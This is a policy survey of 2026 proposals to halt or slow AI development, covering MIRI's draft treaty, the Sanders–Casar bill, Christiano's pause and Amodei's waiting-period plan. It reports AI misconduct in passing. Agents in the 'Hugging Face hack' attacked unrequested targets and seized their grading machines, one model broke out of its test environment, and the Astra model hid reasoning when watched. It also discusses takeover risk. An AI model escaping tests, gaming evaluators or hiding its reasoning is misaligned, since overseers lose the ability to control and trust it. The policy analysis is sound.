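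Yudkowsky has another reason for pessimism about institutions, which he calls the law of continued failure and which would apply at any takeoff speed. He argues that a country incompetent enough to protect everyone's bank account with a plain nine-digit number will not fix the system after a hundred million of those numbers leak, because a country capable of responding well would not have set it up that way. By the same reasoning, authorities who brushed off the risk of AI in 2017 would go on mishandling it after a shock. This is surely too strong to be a law, since governments have sometimes responded to a disaster with the rules they should have had before it, but it is still a reasonable warning against assuming that one more shock will make everyone sensible.

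### What 2026 did to the argument

Loud public alarm about AI arrived in 2026, before any AI had taken over anything, which counts against the literal form of Yudkowsky's forecast. The alarm followed real gains in what AI could do and real incidents, some of them serious, rather than a coincidence or a film. He had also predicted that when AGI was almost complete, the heads of major AI research groups would still be writing articles calling it foolish to worry that AGI might destroy all life on Earth. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI now want developers to slow down or agree on limits. So far events have moved in the opposite direction from his prediction, though AGI may be further off than these leaders think, in which case the prediction has not yet been tested.

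*Pulling the Fire Alarm*, a 2026 post by a software engineer, describes how the engineer came to declare a personal fire alarm more than three years after first considering it. The reasons include an instruction at work to stop writing code by hand, a leading model that its developer had partly withheld as too dangerous, an AI solution to a famous mathematical problem called the Jacobian conjecture, and a model that broke out of its test environment and hacked a competent organisation. A sceptic could question each of these, but together they persuaded the engineer. This gradual persuasion is much closer to Grace's account than to Yudkowsky's. It is only one person's experience, but the engineer hesitated for longer than a rapid takeoff would last.

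Yudkowsky's narrower claim, that no sign would settle for everyone how near AGI is, has held up well. He expected sceptics to say, among other things, that AI still could not hold a sensible conversation. AI systems now can, and people still disagree. But he seems to have been wrong that people would need to agree before they became alarmed.

Anyone who still expects alarm to come too late therefore has to explain why the existing alarm is not enough. One possible reason is that it produces weak measures. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a mechanism to monitor and enforce an optional pause in development, which Dispatches dismisses as a throwaway response to a looming apocalypse. People may also be alarmed about the wrong danger. Fear of hacking, for example, could lead to excellent computer security rules that do not slow AI research.

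Grace also observes that people build fire alarms, which suggests a way to shorten the delay. A dean who decides in advance that everyone must leave when the bell rings isn't frightened when making that decision, and so has no embarrassment to overcome. Grace similarly recommends choosing measurements for AI early and getting authorities to agree on what precautions each result would call for. Pachocki's proposed common limits could work this way if developers settled beforehand what they would do on reaching one. But if the dispute over his perplexity measure is still open when a model nears the limit, the model's developer will have an argument for carrying on.

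## The view that only an international halt would work

Even if OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on a limit and kept to it, every other developer could carry on. People who think only an international halt would work regard this as the basic flaw in company promises and most national laws. In their view, an unsafe superintelligence would endanger everyone, whoever built it, so a limit that covers only some developers would not protect anyone for long.

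The best-known case for this view is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, have since proposed a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They start from the book's thesis that building superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" would lead to human extinction, and ask what governments should do if that is true.

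### Why conduct rules would not be enough

The case for a halt begins with how developers make AI. An automated training process adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers, called weights, and the model's behaviour emerges from them rather than from code written line by line. Researchers can sometimes find patterns in the weights that go with particular outputs, but they cannot edit the weights to give a model a chosen goal. Scher and colleagues add that developers have failed at much easier versions of the problem of controlling a model's behaviour. Users still trick models into producing material that developers have tried to block, and models still cheat on tasks and lie to users despite efforts to stop them. The hardest problems would probably appear only in systems so capable that nobody could recover from a mistake.

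If nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe, neither companies nor inspectors can judge whether one meets a law requiring proof of safety. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes an early case. Safety testers found that OpenAI's Astra model could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told someone was reading. The testers informed OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A regulator with the power to block models that nobody can assess would presumably have stopped the release, but that power can easily amount to a halt.

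The halt has to cover everyone because of competition. Rodriguez points out that a company that holds back for even a week gives its rivals a chance to win customers, investors and researchers. Countries face the same problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

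One can accept much of this without being as certain of catastrophe as Yudkowsky and Soares. Scher and colleagues say that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%, and argue that governments would never tolerate such odds from a nuclear plant. Many more people can accept a case based on those odds. But while someone who thinks catastrophe nearly certain should welcome almost any delay, someone who puts the chance at 10% has to ask how far a halt would reduce the risk, and whether slower, more careful development would reduce it nearly as much with fewer downsides.

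The companies' main answer is that AI systems will do much of the work of making their successors safe. Scher and colleagues think this might succeed if developers were far more cautious than they are now, but they would not rely on it. Early systems may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, while stronger ones would be more useful but also more dangerous if they had the wrong aims.

### The 2025 Statement and Christiano's call for a pause

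In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can do it safely and keep control, and there is "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists among the signatories Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, and Steve Bannon, who is rarely allied with the others. The Future of Life Institute has counted more than 71,000 signatures. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger Zvi, reports that the organisers' own polling found 64% agreement with the position and 5% support for the status quo. The result does not show how many of the 64% would change their vote over the issue.

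Paul Christiano has spent his career inside the institutions that a halt would stop or put in charge. He helped invent the technique of training models on human feedback at OpenAI, later led safety work at the US government's AI institute, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he speaks only for himself. In November 2026 he gave three public lectures, beginning with *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026). He said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and that the odds would be roughly even if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He added that no one can derive such a number from a model or the historical record, so any figure is a subjective opinion.

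In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), a podcast interview from the same month, Christiano put the risk of takeover within the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%. He argued that the leading companies should pause further algorithmic progress until they can secure their weights and research secrets. He reasoned that if a company built a dangerous system and wisely decided not to use it, a rival state could still steal it. The company would then be in a close race and could no longer wait without falling behind. Pausing now to improve security would preserve the option of stopping later, when it mattered most.

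Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, agrees that theft is the larger worry, and thinks people worry too much about rivals overtaking paused American companies by their own efforts. He also expects many listeners to doubt the claim that an AI system could be very hard to dislodge once it had seized control of a company's computers. When OpenAI's agents broke into another company in July 2026, in the Hugging Face hack, they also took over the machines running their evaluation. Christiano thinks a takeover attempt would go much the same way, except that these agents did not see humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. Those are large exceptions, and how frightening the incident seems depends mostly on how easily one thinks a stronger system would develop that view of humans and that ambition.

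Christiano's pause is much more modest than MIRI's treaty. He agrees that nobody can yet control a superintelligence reliably, and thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of working. But he hopes that AI systems will find a solution during the intelligence explosion, a gamble that Scher and colleagues reject. A company could in principle meet his security condition while other countries were still building AI.

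### What the MIRI draft would ban and allow

The draft treaty would put an executive council in charge, with the United States and China as its first members and other powerful states joining later. The treaty's central rule limits the size of training runs.

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
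| Below 10²² operations | Allowed without either |

The ceiling is a tenth of the level at which the European Union's conduct rules begin, and models already on the market in 2025 had exceeded it. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴, so nobody could legally train either of them again. The draft still permits the use of existing models, and it encourages specialised AI, such as self-driving cars.

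The chip rules support the training rules. Member states would find existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory onwards, and inspect how owners use them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. An H100 performs roughly a thousand trillion operations a second, so 16 of them would need about two years of continuous work to reach the ceiling. (They would need only about a week to reach the level at which a run requires approval, so the smaller violations would be much harder to catch.)

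Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research, though they admit that this is normally a bad idea, because the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling, by their estimate by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, after a little more than four years a developer could use 10²² operations to match a model that takes 10²⁴ to train today. The treaty requires no approval for training runs below 10²² operations. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind current language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress, and a new approach might need far fewer chips. The draft treaty would therefore prohibit research that advances general AI capabilities or makes violations harder to detect. Inspectors would interview researchers, governments would protect whistleblowers, and medium-sized training runs could use only approved methods.

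Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because so few people can do the research, probably thousands or tens of thousands. That was a reasonable point in 2025, but it becomes weaker as AI systems learn to do the work. The draft leaves existing models running, and by late 2026 such models were already speeding up AI development at Anthropic. Even if a government interviewed every leading AI researcher in the country, it might not learn what their software was doing. Scher and colleagues argue for stopping before anyone trains a system that can automate much of AI research, because a later treaty would have to control what people do with existing models as well as the training of new ones. That would make it far more intrusive than the one they drafted.

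For countries that refuse to join, the draft provides for export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, then sanctions, and finally unspecified measures to disrupt a project heading for superintelligence. Scher and colleagues compare these measures with past interventions to stop violations of arms-control agreements, which strongly suggests they could include force.

They acknowledge other drawbacks. The United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and the world would go without some benefits of better AI. A government could also misuse the power to track chips and researchers. They reply that the present course is more dangerous to liberty, since a company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in control of it. This argument is persuasive if superintelligence is close, but weaker if it is fifty years away, because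 the surveillance would begin long before the danger it was meant to prevent.

### The Sanders and Casar bill

The MIRI draft is a proposal by researchers, but Congress has a bill of its own to consider. Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. Its main provisions, in the sponsors' announcement as Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* carries it, are these:

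- Nobody may develop or deploy artificial superintelligence. This ban is permanent.
- Developers must pause work on advanced AI until a new federal regulator is running and has set rules and procedures for reviewing models.
- A cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, with scientific advisers, would monitor frontier models at every stage, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as evading shutdown, and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.
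- People who violate or evade the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which ordinarily means dissolution.
- The United States would seek international agreements, and use tools such as export controls, to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world.

After the pause, developers would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Casar also says the bill would immediately halt certain capabilities, including the ability to develop new AI in place of humans. This may be the most important provision for a rapid takeoff, because it applies to the feedback loop before it produces anything superhuman. The clause on destroying a superintelligence is less reassuring, because it would help only if officials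 found the system while they could still switch it off.

The bill has not become law. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it, but the Los Angeles Times considered it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on far milder rules. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that the sponsors want it to be a top priority if Democrats retake both houses. Control of Congress is about to change, but unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends in January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. President Trump could then veto it. The day before the bill appeared, he told the United Nations that "we will only encourage superintelligence", though he seems to have used the word as a grander name for AI in general.

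Even if it passed, the bill would stop only developers within reach of American law. Its international clause commits the United States to seek agreements, which other governments could decline. By MIRI's own estimate, a purely American halt might gain six months.

### Whether anyone could enforce the definition

A ban with prison sentences needs a clear definition of what is illegal, and superintelligence is hard to define. The sponsors have published two definitions. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, includes any system that thinks as well as people do, or better, "across a broad range of domains", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could argue that this describes models already on sale, which match people at programming, mathematics and many other tasks. The definition in the 23 September announcement is narrower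 and requires the system to exceed human performance "across most domains". That probably excludes current models, but it doesn't specify whether the comparison is with average humans or the best ones, or who lists the domains.

Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity. Nobody can safely test for that capability directly, and a developer might not know that its system had it until after training. This could create a legal problem in the United States, where courts can strike down criminal laws that fail to give people fair notice of what is forbidden.

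Supporters of a ban can reasonably reply that legislatures often pass a general standard and let an expert agency fill in the details, and the bill would create an agency with scientific advisers who could do this. A vague limit may also deter, since an executive who faces 20 years in prison for crossing it has good reason to stay well below it, at least if prosecution seems likely. A more convincing reply is that a ban can regulate something measurable that comes well before superintelligence, as the MIRI draft does with its limit on operations. An inspector can then find a violation without deciding how clever the resulting model is. A measurable limit will forbid some harmless systems and need regular revision, but it largely avoids the vagueness objection, which applies to a particular kind of ban rather than to halting AI development.

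### Pausing first and negotiating afterwards

A treaty between the United States and China could take years to negotiate, but a takeoff might last only one year. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, would therefore pause AI research and development before negotiating, as Lifland (2026) explains in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Under this plan, the pause should begin as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious. American leaders should then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seems determined to race regardless, American developers should resume, as slowly as they can without losing, while the United States looks for ways to slow China down.

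The group thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so a domestic slowdown cannot be enough. Amodei, however, calls stopping or pausing both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The fallback in Lifland's plan partly addresses this concern, because if China refuses, the United States will have lost part of its lead but not committed itself to losing the race. But the fallback is also a weakness, since a rival that expects the pause to be temporary may wait for it to end.

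An individual company could try something similar. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes a leading developer that stops its capability research on its own terms, moves the staff to safety work and products, and resumes if nobody follows. The pause would be fairly easy to define, because it would only need to fit the company's own teams. Irving doubts that a promise to pause under certain conditions would be easier to obtain than a pause itself. To keep such a promise, executives would have to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals' likely behavior, which companies seldom do.

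### When a halt would end

The proposals differ most in what would let development resume.

| Proposal | What would end the stop | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 Statement | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Not specified |
| Scher and colleagues' draft | Possibly a years-long record of solving alignment problems, agreement on methods, controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project | The executive council |
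| Sanders and Casar's pause | A working regulator with rules and review procedures | The new department |
| Sanders and Casar's ban | Nothing, since it is permanent | Congress, by repealing it |
| Christiano's pause | Adequate security for weights and research secrets | The companies |

The conditions in the MIRI draft are the most thorough, but they conflict somewhat with the argument for a halt. Scher and colleagues believe that the hardest safety problems will appear only in very capable systems. Nobody could build such systems during a halt, so researchers would have to build their years-long record on weaker ones, and a sceptic could always say that the record did not carry over to more capable ones. The monitored international project might resolve this if it advanced in small steps, but somebody would still have to approve each step without proof that it was safe. Scher and colleagues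 think the whole process may take decades, and say that five years might reduce the risk substantially but might also not be enough.

The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill has almost the opposite defect, because it would end once a department existed and had written its rules, whether or not anyone had learned how to make advanced AI safe. A president who disliked the law could end the pause within months by appointing a like-minded secretary and issuing lenient rules. A slow or obstructive president could extend it indefinitely by leaving the department unstaffed. Sanders had proposed a firmer condition in March 2026, in a separate bill with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to stop the construction of AI data centres. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, that moratorium would last until Congress passed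 comprehensive AI legislation that expressly ended it.

Some people worry that a halt would never end. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds this hard to take seriously. She compares it to a person on fire refusing to let anyone put out the flames for fear of never getting warm again. If AI is as valuable as its supporters think, people will not forget about it. The history of American nuclear power is a reason to take the worry slightly more seriously, since regulators held back a useful technology for decades without anyone deciding to abolish it. But nuclear power offered no military advantage to whichever country resumed first.

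For that reason a halt seems more likely to end too early. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may have to choose between tolerating the risk of a secret foreign project and abandoning the treaty to build superintelligence themselves. Voters could also lose interest, because a successful halt would stop the arrival of new and more frightening systems like those that had persuaded them to accept it. After ten quiet years, they might reasonably doubt that the halt was needed.

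## The view that development should be slowed, not stopped

Voters would be less likely to forget the danger if development slowed instead of stopping, because new systems would keep arriving. Dario Amodei made the best-known case for slowing development in two essays from September and November 2026. He also runs Anthropic, one of the companies that would have to slow down, so his critics have examined its conduct as closely as his arguments.

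### Why Amodei would slow down but not stop

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the Hugging Face hack in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the system grading them. The hack did little damage, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months (between March and September 2027) a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

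Amodei thought the 2023 proposals to pause AI made little sense, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models were then too weak to deceive people much or act coherently in the world, and studying them for signs of later dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models give researchers plenty to study. He believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent the time on alignment. This is a good reason to think delay is more valuable now than in 2023, but not to prefer slowing to stopping, since researchers could also study current models during a halt.

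In the November essay, Amodei gives three reasons against a halt: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The benefits matter to him personally, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. On safety, he argues that the odds of disaster depend on how carefully developers train, test and inspect their models, rather than being fixed, and he thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small".

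Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this belief without explaining it or saying how he would find out if it were wrong. Zvi also wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. If Amodei would, he disagrees with advocates of a halt mostly about whether other countries would comply. If he wouldn't, they disagree about the danger itself, or about how much risk the benefits are worth.

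### Three steps and five principles

The September essay set out three steps, which Amodei did not insist on taking in order.

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as verification allows.

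Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. The second carries legal risk, because rivals who agree to hold back a product can break antitrust law. Știrile ProTV's *Încă un semnal de alarmă în privința Inteligenței Artificiale*, drawing on the Associated Press, reports that the plan might need waivers from the US government. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as writing that laws take time and AI is moving quickly, so companies should set voluntary standards in parallel with legislation. By the end of September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a joint standards body for early 2027, according to Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

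In November Amodei turned to legislation and proposed five principles for a federal law.

| Principle | What it would require | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment each time a company starts to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and public disclosure of serious incidents | Conduct rule |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders, with government power to block a model | Conduct rule that could become a halt |
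| Embedded evaluators | Access like an employee's at every frontier company | Conduct rule |
| Speed limit | A waiting period before a new model may help to improve its successors | Capability limit |
| Pacing the frontier | A cap on the computing power that goes into improving capabilities, or a bar on passing capability thresholds without adequate safety | Capability limit |

The first two principles cover models that a company uses only internally, which matters a great deal if the decisive months of a takeoff come before any product release. On the fifth, UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei prefers agency-set capability thresholds to a cap on computing power. He also wants federal law to be a floor, so that states could go further, and he would not let a company escape liability for harm by showing that it had followed the rules.

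### How the waiting period would work

The speed limit is the principle that bears most directly on a rapid takeoff. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but companies have for years used AI for mundane parts of development, such as writing code to filter data. Because banning all such work would be absurd and banning only full recursive self-improvement might take effect too late, he suggests a delay. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after a company has a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, it could not use that model to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially, and the law would make narrow exceptions for safety work. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away. It would give people time to study a model before it helped build the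 next one.

A fixed wait after each new generation of models could slow a rapid takeoff most near its end, when people would otherwise have almost no time to react. Suppose the first generation takes six months to build, the next takes three, the next one and a half, and so on. Ten generations then take about 12 months, and the last five arrive within eleven days. A 90-day wait after each generation adds 30 months, for a total of about 42, and the last five generations now take more than fifteen months. The early generations lose relatively little speed because they were slow anyway.

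The total of 42 months assumes that capabilities research makes no progress during a wait, which is unlikely because the rule restricts only the newest model and its predecessors could keep working. Suppose that every generation needs the same amount of research, that each model does research twice as fast as the one before, and that older models never get stuck. During the first wait, the old model does half the work of building the second generation. Later, models that have finished their wait are fast enough to complete several generations while a newer one is still waiting. The rule then in effect requires developers to do their research with a model at least 90 days old.

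| Wait after each generation | Months until the tenth model may help with research, if nothing useful happens during waits | The same, if older models keep working |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 12 |
| 14 days | 17 | 14 |
| 60 days | 32 | 19 |
| 90 days | 42 | 22 |

In this version, a 90-day wait gains ten months rather than thirty. The last column probably understates the rule's effect, since an old model may be little help in building one several generations ahead, and the realistic answer is presumably somewhere between the two. These figures depend entirely on the assumption that each generation takes half as long as the last, so they are not forecasts.

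Lifland's much more detailed forecasting model gives less encouraging results than either column. The AI Futures Project's modelling suggests that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are medians with wide uncertainty, and they rest on the generous assumption that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Amodei's wording covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps.

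A stricter law could forbid all capability research during the wait, which would bring the totals back towards 42 months. But it would amount to a series of three-month halts, and Amodei has said he doesn't want a halt.

### What Anthropic has done on its own

Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait as an experiment. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable, though safety work is allowed. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company may lengthen the wait. Lifland's group estimates that applying a 14-day wait throughout a takeoff would delay the automation of AI research by about two weeks.

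Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a large body of data. Amodei said no safety incident caused the delay, and that the company would extend it if safety and security were still inadequate in January. In the meantime, Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. It has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security, with over 100 other employees to follow, and now trains its sensitive models on isolated computing clusters, according to UA.News.

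Smaller-scale research continued during the delay, and Amodei acknowledges that it will make up some of the lost time. Lifland's group estimates that the delay set dangerous capabilities back by only two or three days, which it considers a slight underestimate. The security work may well matter more than the time gained, since secure weights were part of Christiano's condition for ending a pause.

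The embedded evaluators are furthest along. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by mid-October six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They could not access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks and incidents, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can object to these publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed. Other evaluators have less freedom, and those on the lowest of three tiers need Anthropic's approval to publish.

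Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who thinks six people cannot audit a frontier company. Amodei had cited bank supervision as a precedent, but large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. Six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Anthropic also chooses its own evaluators, which weakens their independence. Even so, the arrangement gives outsiders a view of internal models that they did not have in the summer. A legal waiting period would need something similar, because otherwise only the company would know which model was doing the research.

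### The staff letter and the other companies

Amodei's essays followed months of similar statements from the industry. In June Anthropic had suggested a "global coordination mechanism", loosely modelled on nuclear arms control, that could slow or pause development. Scientific American quoted the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubted that the call was genuine. A few days later OpenAI proposed an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*.

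Then, on 28 July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It launched with 1,134 signatures, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and soon had more than 1,200. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signatories. The letter argued that society might need more time, but that competition kept any one company or country from slowing down alone and the world lacked the tools to slow everyone together. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, stresses that this was a request to prepare, not to change the pace immediately. Such a request is easy to sign, so the signatures are weak evidence that the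 signatories would accept a slowdown that cost their employers money.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a game theory problem in which each party does better by defecting, although all would gain from cooperating. According to Inc. Russia, Altman said in July that the hard part was finding a way to slow down that didn't shut out competitors or look like collusion among the leading laboratories.

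Altman backed Amodei's September essay and promised that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators. Elon Musk supported Amodei's call, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said its direction was correct but the details needed work, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta preferred that companies police themselves.

OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's second essay. It proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, because people might be unable to control something far beyond their understanding, even if it were perfectly aligned. Developers could raise the limits as safety methods and human abilities improved, but companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. In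 principle, these limits are stricter than a waiting period. But as UA.News points out, OpenAI does not explain what governments would do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, whereas Amodei wants Congress to legislate.

### Anthropic's interests

Anthropic went public on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion, and Amodei published his second essay eleven days later. In 2025, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had already accused the company of regulatory capture, in which a business shapes regulation to its own advantage, for instance by burdening competitors. Freedom Bunker (2026), a website hostile to the proposal, reprints a post accusing Anthropic of missing its training schedule, describing the delay as restraint, and seeking a law to make rivals wait while it caught up.

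Anthropic also kept releasing models after the September essay. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days later, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November, before the company paused general releases of new frontier models. Dianne Penn, a manager at Anthropic, told CNBC that the company had "called for pacing, not pausing", which is a fair description of what Amodei wrote. Releases are a poor measure of a takeoff's speed, because a company could stop them and still use its best models to build better ones. In some ways that would be worse, since the public would see less.

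Anthropic's lobbying record is harder to defend. Common Dreams (2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who liked most of the November essay but said that the only federal bill Anthropic had backed did none of the sensible things in it. The bill's October draft would have overridden certain state laws and let the government block a model only if it posed imminent catastrophic harm. One of Anthropic's lobbyists has since promised to revise the draft, and Amodei says that he will make passing his five principles one of his top priorities. As a test, Bullock suggests that somebody write the strong bill the essay describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports it.

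The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the charge of regulatory capture, because capture tends to happen slowly and behind closed doors, while this argument is happening in front of a public that is already wary of the industry. A waiting period would also hurt the leading company most. Amodei writes that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a leader that waited 90 days could lose most of its advantage. Anthropic might still gain from such a law if it fell behind, but a rule can benefit both the company that proposes it and everyone else. Amodei's motives matter mainly for predicting whether Anthropic will support the rule once it becomes inconvenient.

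### The regulator

Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video company, quoted by Freedom Bunker, thinks the regulator is the plan's weak point. He complains that Amodei worries at length about controlling AI but never about controlling the officials who could shut it down. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can reliably judge a model's future dangers, so a system that approves models case by case could let companies continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval". Zvi expects that companies could game the risk reports, and says Anthropic has already shown it is willing to write one framework to satisfy a Californian law and another for its own use.

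Amodei's main safeguard is a well-defined administrative process for blocking a model, which should make arbitrary decisions harder. Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgements given the current state of the science, but would still rather the government made them than the companies. The waiting period depends less on such judgements than the rest of the plan does. An official would have to decide whether a model is significantly more capable than the last, which is difficult but much easier than deciding whether it is safe. After that, the law would require only that a set number of days pass.

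### Rivals and the size of the slowdown

A federal law would solve the prisoner's dilemma among American companies, but it would not bind Chinese ones, and Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of them. In the worked example, a wait that added 30 months would far exceed that lead, and even the version that added ten months could use up all of it. So the more a waiting period slows American development, the more it depends on China slowing down too. Amodei proposes holding China back with export controls on chips and better protection against the theft of models, while trying to negotiate. Zvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, particularly if it is judged by whether China could push the frontier forward itself after catching up.

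Critics on the other side say the plan is too weak to achieve what Amodei wants. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, told TechCrunch that nothing in it would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating". Häggström calculates that if six more generations lead to a point of no return, the 14-day wait would add 84 days, and he is appalled that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait unless competitors have to as well. Lifland's group welcomes the waiting period but would make it longer. The wait also seems short by Amodei's own standard. He hoped for an extra year or two, but his 60 to 90 days would provide two to five months by the AI Futures Project's estimates.

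His best reply is that an agency could extend the wait as the evidence got worse, and a company that had practised with 14 days would find 90 easier. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, by the blogger felipecalerof, makes a more general argument for adjustable limits. Nobody knows exactly when the critical period will come, and a pause that starts too early stops progress when safety researchers have little to work with. It also keeps people from learning when the critical period is. A limit that an agency can tighten does not need such exact timing.

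That argument works only if someone tightens the limit, probably within months and against the wishes of very valuable companies. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* therefore proposes starting with a mandatory temporary pause on improving frontier models, including internal ones, because a pause is the simplest measure to enforce, and moving to more refined limits afterwards. However, AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* explains that a restriction on training compute can lead to rapid progress later if governments lift it suddenly and developers can catch up to where they would have been. Replacing the pause with a strict speed limit, rather than letting it lapse, would avoid most of that danger.

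## The view that restriction driven by alarm is unnecessary or harmful

People who want a halt and people who want pacing agree that governments should restrict AI development, but their opponents agree on much less. Two computer scientists at Princeton think a rapid takeoff is unlikely and would rather strengthen society's defences. The Trump administration thinks restraint would make the United States lose its lead. Others, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, worry that frightened people might make the future worse.

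### AI as a normal technology

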